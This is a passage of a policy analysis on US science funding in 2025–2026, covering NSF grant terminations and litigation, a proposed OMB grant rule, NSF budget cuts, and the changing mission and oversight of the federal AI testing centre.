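NSF reinstated many of the UC researchers' grants within about ten weeks of its first letters, which is quick for litigation. Even so, a postdoc can take another job in that time. Lin found that the researchers faced layoffs, interrupted graduate programmes and the possible loss of whole projects, and the Ninth Circuit relied on this finding when it upheld her order. Newsday reported that even after getting grants back, some UC labs hired more slowly and kept certain topics out of their applications.

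Winning in court also didn't stop NSF from withholding money for other reasons. In April 2026 it suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley, claiming that the university had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. One was Foreman's $1.4 million grant for museum exhibits on the Ohlone people's knowledge of nature. NSF had cancelled that grant before and restored it under Lin's order, Newsday reported. The researchers said they had received no foreign money and were baffled.

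Ross, whose project tracks grant cuts, thinks NSF was targeting a university system whose researchers had beaten it in court. This suspicion is reasonable, because the 18 grants covered many unrelated subjects and two had already been restored in *Thakur*. But universities must disclose foreign funding, and an agency may check whether they have. The range of subjects also makes a viewpoint claim harder, because the suspended projects did not express a common viewpoint.

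If NSF had suspended the grants to punish researchers for suing, the researchers would have a separate First Amendment claim for retaliation. They would have to prove that NSF would not have suspended the grants without that motive. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic won a retaliation ruling against the Department of War, but the case did not involve a research grant, so it supports university researchers only indirectly.

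The Department of Energy has shown another way around the viewpoint rule. In October 2025 it ended 284 of the 624 grants it had marked for possible termination, and it admits that it chose them solely by the politics of the state. All but one had a recipient or a place of work in a state that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had two senators aligned with the Democrats. Lin refused a preliminary injunction because the researchers had based the claim on equal protection, under which the government needed only a rational reason for treating the states differently. She had not made a final ruling on the claim when the lawyers returned to court in November 2026. If the government wins, a researcher could lose a grant for openly political reasons and have less protection than if officials had disliked her conclusions.

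A settlement can give researchers more security than an injunction. A proposed agreement would bar EPA from terminating or indefinitely suspending 24 UC grants, or refusing to cover their costs, unless the recipient breaks specified rules and EPA gives proper notice. EPA could no longer end these grants because its priorities had changed. Lieff Cabraser's *EPA and UC Researchers Reach Proposed Settlement of EPA-Related Claims* (2026) adds that eligible projects would get extra time to make up for the disruption, but no extra money. Higher Ed Dive valued the grants at $19 million and reported that an approval hearing was due in December 2026. NSF, which matters far more to AI research, had made no such agreement by the time the government petitioned the Supreme Court.

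Suing is therefore a sensible way for a researcher to protect an existing grant, provided she can show that officials disliked its viewpoint. It does little for someone whose next proposal NSF rejects, because the UC researchers did not challenge how agencies choose new projects. Suing also requires lawyers, and the UC researchers had help from two law firms and the dean of Berkeley's law school. Because they sued as a class, hundreds of their colleagues didn't each need their own lawyer.

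In October 2026, professors at California State University, a separate system from UC, also sued over NSF's termination of their grants. The Ninth Circuit's opinion binds the federal trial courts in California, so these professors start in a much better position than Thakur and her colleagues did. But they sued about 18 months after NSF's first termination letters, when some three-year projects would have been nearly over even without the terminations.

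## New grant rules, slower awards and smaller budgets, August 2025 to December 2026

Since August 2025, the Trump administration has been changing how agencies decide on new grants. Rejected applicants are in a much weaker legal position than researchers whose grants are terminated, because they have no award for a court to restore and no termination letter to use as evidence. NSF rejects about four in five proposals, so applicants can seldom prove that theirs would have been funded if officials had ignored the subject.

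Applicants may not find out that a funder has put their proposals on hold. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reports that NSF's award office put a hold on new grants to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on 9 April 2026. The office was holding 33 proposals from the four universities and their collaborators, all of which had passed merit review. They had waited 91 days on average, compared with the usual ten. None of the researchers Nature contacted had known about the hold. The White House denied acting against the universities, and on 28 May NSF removed the note about the hold from its records for all of them except Princeton. Most of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, physical sciences and engineering, so it is unlikely that anyone picked them for their conclusions. But NSF could delay proposals for their conclusions in the same way,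 without the applicants knowing.

### The order of August 2025

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". It requires political appointees to review discretionary grants before an agency makes them. Agencies must also include in their grant agreements a right to end a grant whenever they think this serves the government's interest, as they already can with contracts. The order also bars grants for initiatives that "promote anti-American values", which a hostile official could interpret broadly enough to include much research on discrimination.

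The law firm Crowell & Moring argued in *Grant Slam* (2025) that the administration had effectively conceded that most existing agreements gave it no such right to end grants. If so, that would help researchers who lost grants in the spring of 2025. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawyers also add clauses to remove doubt about existing rights, and NSF's manual already let the agency end grants that no longer fitted its priorities.

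The next president could revoke the order in a day. In 2026 the White House budget office, OMB, began writing a regulation, which would take much longer to undo.

### The proposed rule

On 29 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed to rewrite the government-wide grant rules, which OMB currently labels guidance. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would make the rules binding regulation and apply OMB's later amendments across the government without each agency adopting them separately. OMB argues that dozens of agencies would otherwise spend months readopting identical text.

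The administration says the rule puts merit and public purpose ahead of political fashion. OMB argues that grants made between 2021 and 2024 often promoted a "woke" agenda, and that applicants wasted effort on diversity requirements unrelated to their projects. This argument has some merit, and applicants who had to attach a diversity plan to an engineering proposal might agree with it.

OMB's evidence about NSF is poor, however. OMB relies on the report by Senator Cruz's staff but misreports it, writing that more than a tenth of "a sample of over three thousand grants" went to questionable projects. The staff objected to all 3,483 of those grants, which made up about a tenth of a total of more than 32,000. OMB also repeats the staff's implausible figures for how fast such grants grew. Its other examples of waste include "AI-powered social media censorship tools", presumably projects like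 WiseDex. As in the 2025 terminations, officials objected to work on online speech and did not mention AI regulation.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit, asked OMB to reconsider the proposal and suggested safeguards in case OMB goes ahead. The table combines the account of the main clauses in *FAS Comment RE* with a list of changes from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

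| Clause | Proposed change | Safeguard the Federation wants |
|---|---|---|
| Review before award (§ 200.205) | A political appointee reviews every discretionary award and may not defer to the peer reviewers | A 30-day limit, criteria published before the application deadline, and written reasons for blocking an award |
| Termination (§§ 200.340–342) | An agency may end a grant when that is in its interest, with a brief reason and no appeal if the ground is its priorities | A written finding based on facts, 90 days' notice and a right to appeal |
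| Existing grants (§ 200.110) | The text does not settle whether the new rules reach a running grant at its next instalment | New awards only |
| Foreign partners (§ 200.220) | Bans on collaboration with more countries, and tighter conditions for all foreign partners | Disclosure of foreign ties, with bans only for defined entities of concern |
| Publication (§ 200.461) | No publication costs unless a statute requires them or the agency approves them in advance | An exemption where the government itself requires free public access |

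The pre-award review matters most for AI research. Appointees would have to check that awards, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). A proposal to make self-driving software more reliable could probably pass, because the administration counts AI among its priorities. A study of whether hiring software discriminates would be less likely to pass, even if reviewers rated it highly.

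NSF staff can already depart from the peer reviews, but they are specialists and have to explain their decision to the applicant. Under the proposal, an appointee with no knowledge of the field could overrule them, and the Federation of American Scientists found no deadline, predictable standard or appeal. Supporters can fairly say that voters elect a president to set priorities and that peer reviewers have never had the final word. The Federation agrees with the administration that merit review has become slow and too cautious, but doubts that another layer of review will help. Of the safeguards it suggests, written reasons would probably help researchers most, because a court could examine them.

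OMB also wants programmes to have goals "aligned with administration policies and priorities". Agencies would apply this when they design a programme, so it could keep a subject out of calls for proposals.

The termination clause would let an agency judge an old grant by the agency's priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination", which the current rules do not clearly allow. A new administration could then end its predecessor's grants simply because it had different aims. Agencies would generally have to include the necessary clause in their awards, so a researcher could no longer argue that hers lacked it. She could still bring a First Amendment claim like the one that protected the University of California researchers, because a regulation cannot override the Constitution.

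The effect on grants already running is less clear. OMB writes in its preamble about applying the requirements to new awards, while AIP reads the termination clause as covering active awards too. The Federation of American Scientists worries about grants paid in yearly instalments. If an agency treats each instalment as an amendment to the award, nearly all of these grants could come under the new rules within a year.

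The seemingly minor clause on publication costs may give opponents their best procedural argument. OMB classified the rule as falling below the threshold for economic significance, $100 million a year, which spared it a full analysis of costs and benefits. The Federation estimates that publishing the results of NSF research alone costs $125 million to $185 million a year, a range extrapolated roughly from the cost per paper at NIH. OMB could reply that the clause only shifts this cost to universities, but it would still count as a cost.

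### Agencies that did not wait

In September, Congress barred OMB from finalising this rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. On 5 November, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that other agencies were getting around the ban, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). They wrote that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirrored OMB's, and that NASA and the departments of agriculture, energy and housing had tried to put parts of OMB's rule into their grant policies.

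NSF had published its draft in June, before the ban. The draft would change the termination provisions and disallow publication costs, according to AIP's *The Week of June 29, 2026* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists noticed that other passages still allow publication costs, which suggests haste. It is uncertain whether NSF would break the law by finalising the draft, because Congress aimed the ban at OMB. The coalition has a good case that finalising it would at least defeat the ban's purpose.

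Some agencies may already be using political review. Zhang (2026) reports in *NASA Funding Delays Raise Alarms for Researchers* that approved NASA grants have faced extra reviews and delays, and that observers fear the agency has quietly introduced the proposed procedure. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* that in September, NSF and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, deleted references to the dangers of political interference from their scientific integrity policies. NSF's old policy had prohibited such interference, and employees who object to an appointee's decision can no longer cite that rule.

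OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said on 9 November that revising the government-wide grant rules was still on his agenda, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). OMB must first consider the public comments. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) put the number at almost half a million, while Inside Higher Ed later reported at least 164,000, possibly because the two counted mass-produced letters differently. Opponents have threatened to sue, and a court could strike down a rule if OMB ignored serious objections.

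### Fewer grants from almost the same budget

NSF was already making far fewer grants before Congress put the rule on hold. The president had asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by 57%, to $3.9 billion, for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress instead gave it $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

By 17 September 2026, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, NSF had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 by the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). It had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier. The number of awards fell by 28% and the money committed by 22%, so larger grants explain only a little of the drop in awards.

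Some of the delay had ordinary causes. The government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and the White House was slow to release NSF's budget. Some programme managers did not learn how much they could spend until mid-June, five months after Congress had approved the money. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reports that NSF had also lost about a third of its staff since January 2025.

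When the budgets arrived, many were much smaller than Congress had intended. In a memo of 18 June, the head of one unit in the mathematical and physical sciences directorate told programme managers that their budget was 30% below the previous year's $260 million. Mervis, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, reported cuts of 20% to 30% or more across hundreds of programmes. The managers had to withdraw grants they had already recommended. "Please do not communicate anything to PIs," the unit head wrote, referring to principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects. Van Deelen (2026) adds that the biology directorate lost $200 million.

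People inside and outside NSF suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme the agency had announced in May for independent research teams outside traditional institutions. Congress had not included the programme in the 2026 budget. NSF pays these teams under a special legal authority instead of through its usual grants and cooperative agreements.

NSF has not confirmed the suspicion, and X-Labs can hardly be the whole explanation. NSF plans to spend the $1.5 billion for X-Labs over a decade, or about $150 million a year on average. Nature found $1 billion of the 2026 budget in a central account that the core programmes could not use, according to a Chinese-language account of its reporting, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026). An anonymous NSF employee said that most of this money was for another programme, Grand Research Challenges, in fields such as advanced materials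 and AI. Neal Lane, who ran NSF under President Clinton, said that holding back so much in one year was unprecedented.

Congress had tried to prevent this by instructing NSF, in a report accompanying the appropriation, not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). A $200 million loss would be within that limit only for a directorate with a budget of at least $4 billion, and none is close to that size. But directions in such reports, unlike the appropriation itself, are usually not binding, and NSF seems to have taken advantage of this.

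NSF's explanation is that it prefers longer and larger awards, which save researchers paperwork. Many scientists would welcome that. Separately from X-Labs, NSF has announced 12 new calls for proposals worth $1.5 billion. They offer up to five years of support for ambitious projects and quick, short grants for untested ideas. These are sensible experiments, but they don't explain why managers had to hide the cuts from the researchers affected.

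### How a flat budget can produce far fewer grants

Another cause of the drop was a change in how NSF pays grants. It used to pay many of them in yearly instalments. Staff told Nature that they now mostly have to pay new grants in full at the start, and NSF has also been paying off the remaining instalments on old ones. This can sharply reduce the number of new grants even if the agency spends its whole budget.

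Suppose a programme has $60 million a year and makes three-year grants of $600,000, paid at $200,000 a year. It can start 100 grants a year, with 300 running at any time. If it begins paying new grants in full up front, it still owes $40 million that year on the 200 older grants, which leaves $20 million for new ones.

| Policy, with a budget of $60 million in each case | Money for new grants | New grants |
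|---|---|---|
| Yearly instalments | $20 million | 100 |
| New grants paid in full | $20 million | 33 |
| The same, with a tenth of the budget held back | $14 million | 23 |
| The same, with each new grant 14% larger | $14 million | 20 |

Holding back a tenth of the budget cuts the programme's remaining new grants by nearly a third, because the programme can't reduce what it owes on old ones. Paying off all the old grants at once would use up the whole $60 million and leave nothing for new grants.

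Paying grants in full reduces the number of new grants only temporarily. In the second year of this example, the programme owes only $20 million on old grants and can start 67 new ones, and in the third year it is back to 100. NSF's actual drop was smaller, partly because it already paid many grants in full. Some of that drop should reverse by itself, but the share due to the $1 billion account will last as long as NSF keeps money there. Researchers who win a grant are better off under the new system because NSF can no longer withhold the next instalment, though it can still terminate the grant.

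NSF also has until September 2027 to spend its 2026 money, so it can still award the unspent part. But a late award won't bring back a postdoc whom a lab had to let go while waiting.

### The dismissal of the National Science Board

The National Science Board, which oversees NSF and was best placed to question these decisions, had already lost its members. On 24 April 2026, all 22 received emails ending their appointments immediately. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported that they got no explanation.

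*Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the White House later pointed to *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. The White House said the ruling raised doubts about whether people without Senate confirmation could exercise the National Science Board's powers. This is a real legal question, because Congress dropped the confirmation requirement for board members in 2012. But the president could have left the board in place while asking Congress to restore the requirement. The seats were still empty in September.

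The board had been losing influence before that. Its former chair, Victor McCrary, said NSF's leaders had orders not to share spending plans with anyone, including the board. The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) reports that members told Nature the orders came from OMB. Even a full board might therefore not have known about the central account in time to object. NSF had no board when it announced X-Labs the following month and cut the budgets of its core programmes a month later.

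### Why the loss of social science matters for AI

NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences fared worst. It usually makes hundreds of awards a year, but by 28 May 2026 it had made seven, according to Riddle's *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science*. By late August it had made 84, about 11% of its average, mostly for work on AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, political science, economics, archaeology and geography had received no new grants.

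Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, told Riddle that this would make AI less safe. He said the AI failures he thinks of are "almost all at that human-AI intersection point". He mentioned people who become attached to chatbots, effects on mental health, deepfakes, and whether users can trust what a system tells them. In his view, computer scientists build the systems, but making them safe depends heavily on psychology and other social sciences.

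Culotta is largely right about AI harms research, but "almost all" goes too far. Self-driving software can misread a road without any human misjudgement, and engineers are the right people to fix it. A computer scientist can also build a detector that recognises most fake videos. But someone has to run a psychology experiment to find out whether a warning label changes what viewers believe, and economists or political scientists have to compare places with and without a law requiring labels to find out whether it reduced fraud. If only the detector gets funding, legislators will know that labels are technically possible but not whether they do any good.

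The White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration was committed to American dominance in new technologies, "not in ideologically driven social sciences". Desai did not address Culotta's point about what the technology itself needs, though an elected government is entitled to that preference and some social science is ideological. NSF's few awards support Culotta, since the agency kept funding social science that concerns AI and human decisions. A psychologist who studies how people use chatbots therefore still has a chance of funding, and a much better one than a sociologist who studies whom hiring software excludes or a political scientist who compares AI laws.

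More money for AI would not automatically fill this gap, because most of it pays for building AI or using it in other sciences. An AI programme could fund research on harms, but its managers would have to want to do so and find reviewers who can judge a survey or a field experiment. The computing directorate would also have less money under the administration's 2027 budget, which proposed cutting its funding by 63%.

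### The 2027 request

The administration wants $4 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, 54% less than Congress provided for 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reports that the agency would make 2,100 research grants, compared with 5,800 in 2025, and that the average grant would be 14% larger. Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF's budget, says 7% of applications would succeed, down from 19%.

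The social science directorate would close. Its continuing grants in fields the administration favours, such as behavioural and cognitive science, would move elsewhere in NSF. Widder notes that no statute requires the directorate to exist, so it is easier to abolish than NSF's technology directorate, which Congress created.

AI funding would fall too, by 32%, although NSF ranks AI among its most strategically important subjects. AI's share of the budget would still grow by about half because the rest of the agency would shrink even more, but AI researchers of every kind could have less to spend.

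A cut of this size is unlikely. Congress rejected a nearly identical request the year before, while Republicans controlled both chambers, and Widder describes the appropriations committees as NSF's most dependable supporters. Rejecting these requests has kept the agency's budget from collapsing, but after inflation the 2026 appropriation is worth almost exactly what NSF received in 2006.

### What the new Congress can change

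In November 2026, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. They take control of both chambers in January 2027. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee, said in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* that she wants spending laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. midterms bring new focus to weather and science in Washington* (2026) predicts that NSF will be an early priority.

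The most useful step would be for Congress to put into the appropriation itself what it left in the accompanying report in 2026. A binding minimum for each directorate, including social science, would make it much harder for NSF to move a billion dollars into a central account. Congress could also renew the ban on OMB's rule and extend it to similar rules at other agencies. This rider would protect research, but it would need renewing every year, like the riders that opponents of gun research and political science once used to stop work in those fields.

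Committees can also investigate, for example by demanding NSF's spending plans or the list of misinformation grants that, according to a DOGE official, the White House wanted ended in May 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *These California lawmakers are positioned to reshape Washington’s climate agenda* (2026) points out that they cannot stop the president from issuing orders. But officials may be more careful about blocking a grant if they expect to explain the decision under oath.

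A separate law to protect grants would probably fail unless many Republicans supported it. Democrats are six votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators) needed to override a presidential veto. Provisions inside a spending law have better prospects, because vetoing a spending law can shut down the government. Trump signed the September stopgap, which included the ban on OMB's rule.

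The ban expires on 11 December, about three weeks before the Democrats take over. Unless the outgoing Congress extends it, OMB could finalise the rule during those weeks. The new Congress could then pass a law to cancel the rule, but the president could veto that too.

Congress also can't choose individual researchers, and wouldn't want to. If it reserved $200 million for social science in 2027, NSF would have to spend the money on that field, but a political appointee could still approve every study of how to make workers trust AI and reject every study of whom AI harms. To make that harder, Congress would have to pass a law on how agencies choose grants, for example by requiring the written reasons that the Federation of American Scientists has asked for.

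## The US government's own AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

Government scientists have less protection than the university researchers who sued over their grants, because they have no grant for a court to restore and the First Amendment offers them little help. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. If an official tells a government laboratory to withhold its findings, the staff can argue, resign or talk to a reporter.

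The federal AI testing centre has had three names since 2023 and three leaders since April 2026. It has kept its budget, continued to test new models, and gained more supporters than one would expect for such a small office.

### An office without a law of its own

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. Congress passed no law creating it, but NIST already had the authority to study AI and develop voluntary standards, so it could open an office for that work. No law says what the office must do, who should lead it or whether it has to exist. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis on a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies are legally obliged to listen to the centre.

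The Commerce Department ran the institute on its own authority, so the institute was quick to set up and a Commerce Secretary could change its name or mission with an announcement. This authority probably also helped the institute survive, because the department could keep it open after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The companies' cooperation was voluntary too. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Kelly left in February 2025.

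### Studies that NIST kept to itself

The first known case of withheld research dates from before Trump took office. In October 2024, a few dozen researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to make AI systems misbehave. They found 139 new ways to do it, such as getting the systems to leak personal data. They also tried out NIST's own guidance on AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

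Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had written a report on the exercise near the end of Biden's term but never published it. Anonymous sources told Wired that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One source compared the atmosphere to that around research on climate change or cigarettes.

There is no evidence that anyone from the incoming administration asked for this. NIST's managers seem to have guessed what their next bosses would dislike, much as CDC officials did with firearm research after 1996. They had reason to worry, because Jim Jordan's staff on the House Judiciary Committee attacked both the institute and NIST's risk framework in December 2024. But they may have guessed wrong, since a report that found fault with NIST's guidance would have been useful to the people who wanted to get rid of it.

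### The threat to probationary staff

On the Trump administration's first day, its personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires, and they are much easier to dismiss than other civil servants. By February 2025, NIST was reportedly preparing to dismiss around 500 of them. Virtually all of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation, so the cuts could have left it with almost no staff.

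The institute avoided the firings. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* recounts that the personnel office later added a paragraph to its memo saying it was not directing agencies to fire anyone. Nothing suggests that the original memo was aimed at AI safety. The institute was at risk because it was a new office with mostly new employees.

The same essay, in a newsletter on AI policy, makes a conservative case for keeping the institute and giving it more money. Under Biden, "AI safety" had come to cover topics from biased algorithms to human extinction, which made the subject polarising. But most of the institute's staff were worried about catastrophic risks and had not published anything the author would call "woke". The author thought critics were blaming the institute for its parent agency's interests, and that the government would need to test AI systems for dangerous abilities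 whoever was president.

### What the partner agreement left out

The institute also worked with a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits, whose members signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST. In early March 2025, NIST sent them a new version of the agreement. Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

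The old agreement had encouraged work on discrimination by AI models based on gender, race, age or wealth. The new one dropped this, along with work on tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing where it came from.

By doing this, NIST changed what the government asked of researchers. It didn't take away anyone's grant, since members of such a consortium normally pay for their own work. It is reasonable to ask about ideological bias, because a chatbot that leans to one side can mislead many people, and researchers can measure the lean. It is harder to see why unequal treatment of political opinions deserves more attention than unequal treatment of women and men.

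### From safety to security

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release under which the institute would have kept "safety" in its name and had largely the same responsibilities. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him as saying that people had for too long used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security".

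Lutnick gave the centre a narrower mission, which it still has. It tests commercial AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems.

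The Department of Commerce also told the centre to represent US interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This makes opposition to AI regulation part of a research body's mission, whereas NSF never mentioned AI regulation when it terminated grants. The duty can conflict with the centre's testing. If the centre finds that an American model can help people make a weapon, European regulators will want to cite the finding, even though the centre is supposed to argue against them.

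The change of mission was fairly mild for technical AI safety research. Security testing was already much of what the institute did, and companies kept working with it. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could test what the models could do. AI harms research fared worse, because discrimination and consumer deception are not on the list of risks.

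### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House forced him out after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. If they were right, the centre lost a well-regarded scientist because of his former employer, and his views on regulation may have played no part.

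His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since then.

The centre had little influence over the biggest decisions of those months. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall was reportedly briefed on the models' technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre's evaluations had little effect.

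### The halt in public reports

In early June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. On their instructions, the centre had already taken down the May announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The stated reason was an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The centre was to publish nothing while the agencies carried out the order.

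This is a reasonable argument for a short pause. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and the government needs to decide which results to classify. But officials set no public end date, and in November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

AP's description is slightly too strong. In July the centre and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The centre's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out in mid-June. Security can't fully explain the halt, because the centre could still publish the Kimi K3 assessment, which was about the same abilities that the order covers. An obvious difference is that a bad result for a Chinese model doesn't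 embarrass an American company.

Even the centre's reports on Chinese models now contain less. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study this and publish the results where appropriate. Such findings are hardly security secrets, since anyone can question a chatbot and see whether it repeats Communist Party talking points.

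The Journal's sources described a contest over who should control testing, so the motive for the halt was probably not hostility to regulation, though the public loses the findings either way. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security officials to have more say, while some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by anybody would slow companies down.

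### Closer to the White House

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission on the centre's website is very similar to the one from 2025, so this change seems to matter much less than the previous change.

A change in who supervises the staff could matter more. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CNA also reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six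 months earlier to help manage the centre.

In November, two former government officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement is hard for outsiders to check, because the centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department and no published order specifies who approves its findings.

Critics fear that the White House will soften or hide the findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that often opposes the administration, told AP that officials were treating AI model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret. He thought this pushed aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He also said that officials should be explaining such important public decisions openly, but were not.

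Others think the centre could gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. They have a decent argument. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in the summer, the centre was at a distance from the White House, and its technical work seems to have made little difference. Testers may do more good by giving officials bad news in person than by publishing careful reports that no official reads.

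Neither side has much evidence yet. Nobody has shown that an official altered a finding, and the centre has not received more money. But one of its two new supervisors, Cairncross, helped stop its reports in June, which favours the critics. Softened findings would also be very hard to detect if the centre doesn't publish them. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, in which the centre has a role, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text had still not been released. Outsiders therefore can't compare what the centre does with what it is supposed to do.

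### Who defended the centre

Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, the AI testing centre has useful allies outside Congress. OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's powers, and in June called for giving it more resources and responsibilities.

OpenAI's support is partly self-interested. A company that voluntarily submits models to engineers at NIST has a good idea of what will happen next. If security agencies were in charge, an official might consider its new model too risky and delay the release. OpenAI is still in a good position to judge the quality of the centre's work.

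Some Republicans in Congress also supported the centre. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let it keep publishing "to the extent possible". His letter praised the administration's attention to security and said that open findings help the whole research field (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also mentioned the centre's work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, work that warns American businesses against using them. In February, Republican senators Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had joined two Democrats on a bill to write the centre into law.

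In January even Kratsios called putting CAISI into law an "important part of the larger AI agenda", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He wanted the centre to concentrate on standards, which he thought would help industry adopt AI.

These allies want different things from the centre. What they agree on is roughly that somebody competent should measure what AI systems can do.

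### Ten million dollars

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP puts this at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's institute. Transformer puts the total at around $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

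Congress did not guarantee the centre the $10 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending bill, which called for "no less than" $55 million for AI research at NIST but "up to" $10 million for the centre. NIST could therefore have given the centre $3 million, spent the other $52 million on other AI research, and still have done what Congress asked.

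Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The experts it needs can easily earn more at a company, so he would like them to join the government for limited "tours of duty".

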